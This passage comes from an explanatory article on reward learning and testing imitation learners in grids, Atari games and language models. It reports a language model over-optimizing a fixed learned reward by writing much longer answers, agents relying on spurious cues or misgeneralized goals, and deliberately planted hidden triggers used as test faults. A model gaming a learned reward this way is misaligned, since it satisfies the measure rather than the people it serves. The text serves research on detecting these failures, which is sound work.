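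About 130 people served as the comparison. Each practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and a modified version for 15 minutes each. People did much better on the modified version in 11 games and somewhat better in two. They did slightly worse in one and clearly worse in Ms. Pac-Man, whose new maze may have caught them when they were tired. The most robust of the standard agents, IMPALA, lost more than half its performance in 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more. (Averaged over a larger set of variations, IMPALA still scored above expert humans, so a large drop doesn't always mean poor play.)

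In Pong, the computer opponent's paddle follows the ball, so an agent can use the paddle to judge the ball's height. When researchers made the opponent stand still after returning the ball, the game was no harder, but agents that relied on the paddle lost that cue.

These results support the concern that an agent can score well while basing its decisions on the wrong things, but they don't show that every agent had a wrong goal. An agent that has never seen stationary traffic may have the goal of crossing the road and still not have learned what to do in it. On a grid, solving exactly for the best policy under a learned reward can distinguish a wrong goal from a failure to learn how to act, but these agents had no separate learned reward.

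### A language model with an inspectable reward

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, July 2026) applies the tools used in grid-world research to language models. Its method, PARED, works much like GAIL, except that the discriminator sees only eight named features of a response: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the length, and the proportions of various topics. The discriminator has a weight for each feature, each feature's square and each product of two features, so a researcher can read what it rewards. The reward for the whole response is log D, where D is the discriminator's output.

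GPT-5.1 wrote 4,000 answers as demonstrations, half for adults and half for children. The learner was Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model. Another language model compared how each trained model and the original Qwen answered new prompts.

| Training | Share of decided comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on the demonstrations | 79.0% |
| PARED alone | 72.1% |
| Fine-tuning, then reward for helpfulness and harmlessness scores only | 73.8% |
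| Fine-tuning, then PARED | 85.8% |

Supervised fine-tuning is behavioural cloning for text. PARED alone did worse than fine-tuning, but it improved the fine-tuned model when applied afterwards. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED alone did better than fine-tuning, at 64.6% against 57.9%. The third row is a control, which shows that the discriminator added something beyond the two quality scores. This did not hold on a second model, Gemma 3-4B, where rewarding the two scores directly after fine-tuning won 75.9% of comparisons and PARED won 61.8%.

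The most instructive experiment concerns over-optimization, in which a policy collects more of a learned reward without getting better at the task. Wiliński and colleagues fitted the discriminator once and kept it fixed while they trained the fine-tuned model. The reward had positive weights on length, and average answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens (words or parts of words), although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the discriminator scored the model's answers above the demonstrations in about 92% of pairs, but the model won only 58.1% of comparisons, far fewer than before this training.

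Refitting the discriminator to the model's recent answers kept the average length near 648 tokens and gave the 85.8% in the table. Removing length from the features worked almost as well, with 83.7% for a fixed discriminator and 84.6% for a refitted one. Either remedy was enough here, but a researcher has to know which feature is causing the problem before removing it.

PARED avoids termination bias because it gives each response a single score. Length still caused trouble because it was one of the features. The fixed discriminator had learned which responses looked like demonstrations among those it had seen, but its formula kept giving higher scores to longer responses far beyond that range. Similarly, a hazard penalty inferred from a few short detours fits the recordings but fails on longer detours.

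Wiliński and colleagues thus addressed several concerns familiar from grids by restricting the form of the reward, inspecting it, adding a control without a discriminator, and checking what happens under further optimization. The study measured one language model's preferences as judge and the distance between the answers and the demonstrations on the eight features. That distance fell by 69% for Qwen and only 10% for Gemma on the same prompts. The study didn't measure whether the reward matched an intended one, since nobody had written one down. The researchers point out that, despite the title, all the demonstrations came from models instead of people, and that the judge may favour certain styles or lengths.

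### What grids leave out, and the case for using them anyway

A grid with labelled tiles gives the learner the right features from the start. PARED similarly gives its learner eight scores, whereas the MAGICAL robots and most of the Atari agents had to learn which features of an image mattered. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) defends this simplicity, arguing that simple environments limit the number of possible explanations for a result. It adds that they can serve as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that behaves unsafely in a simple environment is unlikely to be safe in a more complex one. DERAIL compares its tasks to unit tests for similar reasons.

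By this argument, a failure on a grid is evidence about larger systems, but a pass is very little evidence. The Atari experiments offer some support. Agents that received a list of objects instead of raw images coped well with changed colours but still performed worse after most changes to the gameplay, so a test without any perception would have caught part of the problem. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) proposed starting with toy environments, reshuffling the obstacles every episode so that the agent can't memorise them, and moving to real environments once a method works.

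Simulated demonstrators are another simplification. Orsini and colleagues compared human and program-made demonstrations of opening a door and hammering a nail. People sometimes sat idle before acting, and they could end an episode when they felt they had finished, while the learner always had to continue for 200 steps. Learners trained on human data did better with smaller discriminators, more safeguards against overfitting, and discriminators that ignored the demonstrator's actions. Orsini and colleagues conclude that program-made demonstrations are a poor proxy for human ones, though they had human data for only two tasks.

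On the short-detour grid, a person who pauses for three moves before setting off loses 3 points. A noisy-choice learner could infer that delay hardly matters, and get the trade-off between moves and hazards wrong. The best response is to add such habits to a simulated demonstrator once someone has observed them, or to have people give the demonstrations in the toy environment, as the Lunar Lander and MAGICAL experiments did. Either way, the scoring stays exact. But human players may not pursue the goal in their instructions, and a simulation will still lack habits that nobody has noticed.

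The lack of a written intended reward is harder to get around. Regret, EPIC and STARC all need one, and nobody has one for a helpful assistant or a considerate driver. The best defence of toy systems here is an analogy in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which compares simplified AI systems to laboratory mice with induced diseases. Researchers build a system with a known fault, such as a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour, and check whether a safety method finds it. For reward learning, they could similarly train a large model on a reward they wrote, record its behaviour, and test whether another learner recovers that reward. This would keep the grid's main advantage, a known reward, at a much larger scale, but any reward simple enough to write down may also be unusually easy to recover.

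A grid test can be too pessimistic about a learner with prior knowledge. A short detour around some tiles gives little evidence of how large the penalty for crossing them is, but a person who hears that the tiles are lava will guess that it is enormous. A language model trained on human writing presumably would too. *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation* cites evidence that even 14-month-old infants can carry a demonstrated action over to objects of a different colour or shape. A learner that relies on prior knowledge might fail on a grid of arbitrary symbols and still do well in a kitchen, which weakens the argument that a learner that fails a simple test will also fail a complicated one.

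Ambiguous toy environments are a good way to measure a learner's default preferences. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. Nothing in training favoured colour over shape, but the agent chose the yellow gem 89% of the time, so the preference came from the learner. An experimenter could test hazards in the same way by giving a language model identical demonstrations twice, once with the tiles called "lava" and once with a meaningless name. The difference between the two inferred penalties would show how much the name contributed. In a further run, the demonstrator could cross the "lava" whenever that saved a single move, to measure how many demonstrations it takes before the model's inferred penalty reflects them rather than the word.
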